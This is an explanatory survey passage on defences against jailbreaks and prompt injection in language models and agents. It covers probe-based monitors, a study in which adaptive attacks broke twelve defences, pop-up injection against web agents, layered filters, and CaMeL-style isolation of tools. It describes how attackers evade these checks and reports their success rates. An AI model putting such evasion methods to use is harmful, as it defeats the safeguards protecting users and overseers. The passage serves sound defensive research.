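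A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the system averages the probe's scores over a sliding window. In a window of 16 tokens, for example, one score of 8 and fifteen scores of −2 average about −1.4, which counts as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of conversations. The previous generation had refused 0.38%. The new system used less than one-fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that read every exchange. In over 1,700 hours of testing, people paid to break the system found no single strategy that drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

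This is a stronger test than a fixed set of attacks because the testers could adapt. But they worked by sending prompts, so the result applies to attackers without access to the weights, and how much it shows depends on the testers' skill. An earlier two-stage version without probes had passed the same kind of test, but experts outside the paid programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

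Cunningham and colleagues also report that a probe and an external classifier work better together than either does alone, apparently because they detect different signs of harm. This evidence comes from a static collection of jailbreaks, so it shows only that the two make different mistakes on attacks that did not target the pair. Both depend on text that the attacker influences, so the probe is another condition for the attacker to meet, not an independent check.

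Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from requests for help with legitimate security work. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a prompt of 100,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 100 tokens gets only a thousandth of the weight. The team prefers a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short harmful passage can still trigger it.

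This probe can also be combined with a language model. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Such a combination could have a lower error rate than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

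Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that existing detectors of this type failed against attackers who knew about them. They report 85% detection for their own detector in an adaptive test they ran themselves. The Gemini team presents probes as a supplement to other measures, including some that apply to users instead of single prompts. Such measures can use an account's history, which an attacker cannot change by rewording one prompt, though the attacker may be able to open a new account.

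## Twelve language-model defences tested in 2025

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, which the probes in Claude and Gemini are meant to catch, the user attacks the model. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools such as an email account. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may send private files to a stranger.

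Both attacks work because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents as one sequence of tokens.

### What changes from images

In an image, an attacker can change a pixel by any small amount and use the gradient to choose the change. Text is discrete, so the attacker can only replace one token with another, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a replacement.

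Attacks on language models usually have no perturbation budget either. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain why in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The correct label for an image depends on the image, so the budget exists to rule out uninteresting attacks such as turning a cat into a dog. A language model should never give instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt, so there is no reason to limit the prompt.

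Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the model's answer means, and harm has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. The judge can be wrong, and an attack on the model may fool the judge too. A defence that used the same judge to block answers would get a perfect score, because it would block every answer the judge counted as harmful.

Most guarantees from image classification cannot be stated for a language model whose attacker may write any text. Robust accuracy and the inner maximum in adversarial training both require a set of allowed changes, and a smoothing certificate covers only changes within a given radius. A guarantee here would have to establish that no prompt produces a harmful answer, and nobody can prove that without a formal definition of harm. Researchers could limit the attacker to adding, for example, 20 tokens, but real attackers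 can rewrite the whole request.

For these reasons, Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences. They also report an opposing view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a language model has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must be able to give every label in the right context.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

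In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published attacks on twelve defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose the defences to cover a wide range of techniques, so the results do not show how often language-model defences fail in general. The twelve fall into four groups:

- Prompting. Spotlighting marks which text is untrusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised against known jailbreaks.
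- Training on known attacks. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal activations when they start to lead to harmful text. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train models to ignore injected instructions.
- Filters. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for attacks in the text.
- Secret knowledge. Data Sentinel and MELON run an extra test whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

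All the attackers worked in a loop, proposing texts, scoring them, keeping the best and using the results to propose better ones. They differed in how they searched and in what they could see:

- The gradient attacker had access to the model's gradients. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO, because such attacks are still unreliable on text. The method they used normally takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens.
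- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that learned from its scores. It saw the defended system's outputs and had a description of the defence from the original paper. The scores also used the probabilities that the target model gave to particular texts.
- The search attacker used a language model to rewrite its most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per case. It saw the system's outputs and, for filters, the confidence score.
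- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know whether a defence was present.

For each defence, the team picked the attackers it thought most likely to succeed.

### Results

The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, rose above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The contestants beat every challenge.

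The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, whereas static attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the same static attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Against RPO, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases and the gradient attack in 96%.

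Defences trained on known attacks did no better. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of image classifiers trained against weak attacks. Searching for new attacks throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, is much harder with text because the searches are slow.

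The table covers the defences the team tested with general-purpose models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with planted instructions. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
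| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. The undefended model would therefore have looked perfectly secure in a static test, but the search attack broke it in 75% of cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break the defended versions as well, but they did not test this.

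The two secret tests also failed. The attacker redirected a model protected by Data Sentinel to a different task, which it did with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. Keeping MELON's design secret would have given little protection, because on Llama 3.3 an attacker who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one with full knowledge.

These results cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the team mostly followed each defence's original test. Circuit Breakers was tested on harmful requests, StruQ on attempts to make a model print a fixed phrase, and the filters on planted instructions. The Protect AI results in the table also leave out some attack goals that the filter made impossible.

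As a group, people did better than the automated search. In each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Unlimited effort and the cost of an attack

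Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on their attackers' computing power because they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as in cryptography, but they don't count a defence as secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics cards can break it in 24 hours. A defender could object that this is unfair, because a defence may be worth having if it makes attacks too slow or expensive for most people.

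Most of the successful attacks also needed few queries. The median successful search on AgentDojo took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and searches usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

The effort needed to break a defence is still worth measuring, because two defences that both eventually fail may differ greatly in how long they resist attack. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These rates depend on who took part and how hard they tried, so they are only a rough guide.

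A curve of attack success against the number of attempts gives more information than a single rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests could limit many attackers to a small number of attempts, where their success rate is lower.

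However, the resources measured for an attack are only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because a better attack may need fewer. Once someone publishes a working attack, others can also copy it with almost no effort, if it works on their target.

### Web agents in November 2026

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (not the TRADES team) tested agents that browse websites for a user in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). They put pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a request to sign in again, but its button led to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download. The destination appeared in the page's code but not in the screenshot. An attack succeeded if the agent typed something into the login page, granted the permission or requested the file before the defence intervened.

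Combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three traps gave 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot, while a browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. In the adaptive test, a language model given a description of how the defence worked rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence or the agent. It had no access to the defence's weights.

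Without a defence, the fixed pages succeeded 89.3% of the time against the browser-use agent and 92.0% against the computer-use agent. The table gives the rates for four defences and the average over all of them.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, checks screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
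| DeAction, compares actions with the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

Most of the defences had already failed on the fixed pages. Several of them stopped nearly all attacks from an older benchmark whose pop-ups stated the malicious request openly, so they seem to have relied on suspicious wording. Adapting the attacks made the most difference against the few defences that had seemed to work. SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, because plain borders in the browser-use screenshots had triggered its check on image complexity.

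Attack pages optimised against one model also worked against two others behind the same defences, with average success rates between 83.9% and 94.7%. All three were fairly small models with public weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial agents.

The detectors raised no false alarms on ordinary pages, but DeAction interrupted the browser-use agent in 43 of 60 harmless runs. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, which cut the attack success rate to zero, but the retrained detector flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The comparison uses success rates from the fixed pages, so Zhang and colleagues apparently did not run a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

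### Layered filters in November 2026

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) combines existing defences against jailbreaks into two layers. The first marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder after it. The second has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it seems harmful.

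They tested 300 harmful requests on two small open models, first with fixed prompts and then with an attacking language model that had ten attempts at each request. The false-refusal rates were measured on 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so they would be lower in ordinary use.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts | False refusals, Qwen | False refusals, Llama |
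|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.6% |

The fixed test was a poor basis for choosing between two of the defences for Llama. Spotlighting and the safety reminder looked equally good on it, but an attacker with ten attempts beat Spotlighting about twice as often as the safety reminder.

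Bayoumi and colleagues call their attacker adaptive, but its only information about the defence came from the replies. Most of its gain on Qwen came from having more attempts. It defeated the layered defence on 48 of 100 sampled requests when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not. An attacker who knew the defence's design might do better.

Stronger defences also caused more false refusals for each percentage point they cut from attack success. On Qwen, the safety reminder lowered attack success by 11.7 points for each extra point of false refusals, while both layers together lowered it by only 2.9. The team had first tried to spare harmless users by defending only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. They dropped the classifier because it passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

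### Limiting what an agent can do

Programmers once faced a similar problem with databases, where attackers typed commands into forms meant for data. They solved it by fixing the structure of each command before inserting the data, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious input, as Narisetty and colleagues note. Language models do not separate instructions from data in this way, so several recent defences separate them outside the model.

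The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the system handles a request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program containing the necessary tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
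3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model with no access to tools reads the text.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email Anna a summary of some meeting notes, and the notes contain an instruction to send them to a stranger. The planning model never receives the notes, so the program it writes emails only Anna.

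Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. The policies can also stop private data from going to the wrong person. But an injection can make the summary misleading, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated ways to leak information indirectly. The design also doesn't suit tasks that require the agent to act on what an email says. It offers no protection against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful.

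The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each uses CaMeL. One agent may put text from a database into its instructions to another, which then treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues used this method to send job applicants' data to an outside address. Their remedy is to pass untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read.

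In a fixed set of attacks on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. These rates are weak evidence on their own, since the attack success rate against GPT-5.5 was 0.0% even without a defence. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Narisetty and colleagues cite a smaller drop for a single agent, from 84% to 77%, with almost three times as many tokens.

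Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios, where the plan does not depend on the untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds on this kind of defence, warn that most tests of such systems have used static attacks. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The agent, a weak open model, also completed fewer tasks, 27.1% instead of 45.2%. The adaptive attack's success rate may be low partly because the attack was weak.

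How a defence is implemented also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that run shell commands and found that neither clearly reduced attack success. This result applies only to those adaptations.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proved a guarantee of this type with a computer proof checker. The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and tool controls, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell apart two values of the user's private data, the attacker can also tell them apart through the reference agent.

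For example, a user may allow an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. By this definition, an injection that obtains a password reset code is a leak, but one that obtains the calendar is not, because a genuine request would have obtained it too.

The theorem applies when the system withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools. Any fixed plan is then relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes and however readily the model obeys. The proof needs no perturbation budget because it relies on the missing tools, not on the model's judgement. The withdrawal must be immediate, however. If the agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool, an injection can make it send the secret before the tool is withdrawn.

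The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. The rule also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply to it. A system that blocked every tool call would satisfy the definition but be useless, so whether the agent can still do its job needs a separate test. The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow.
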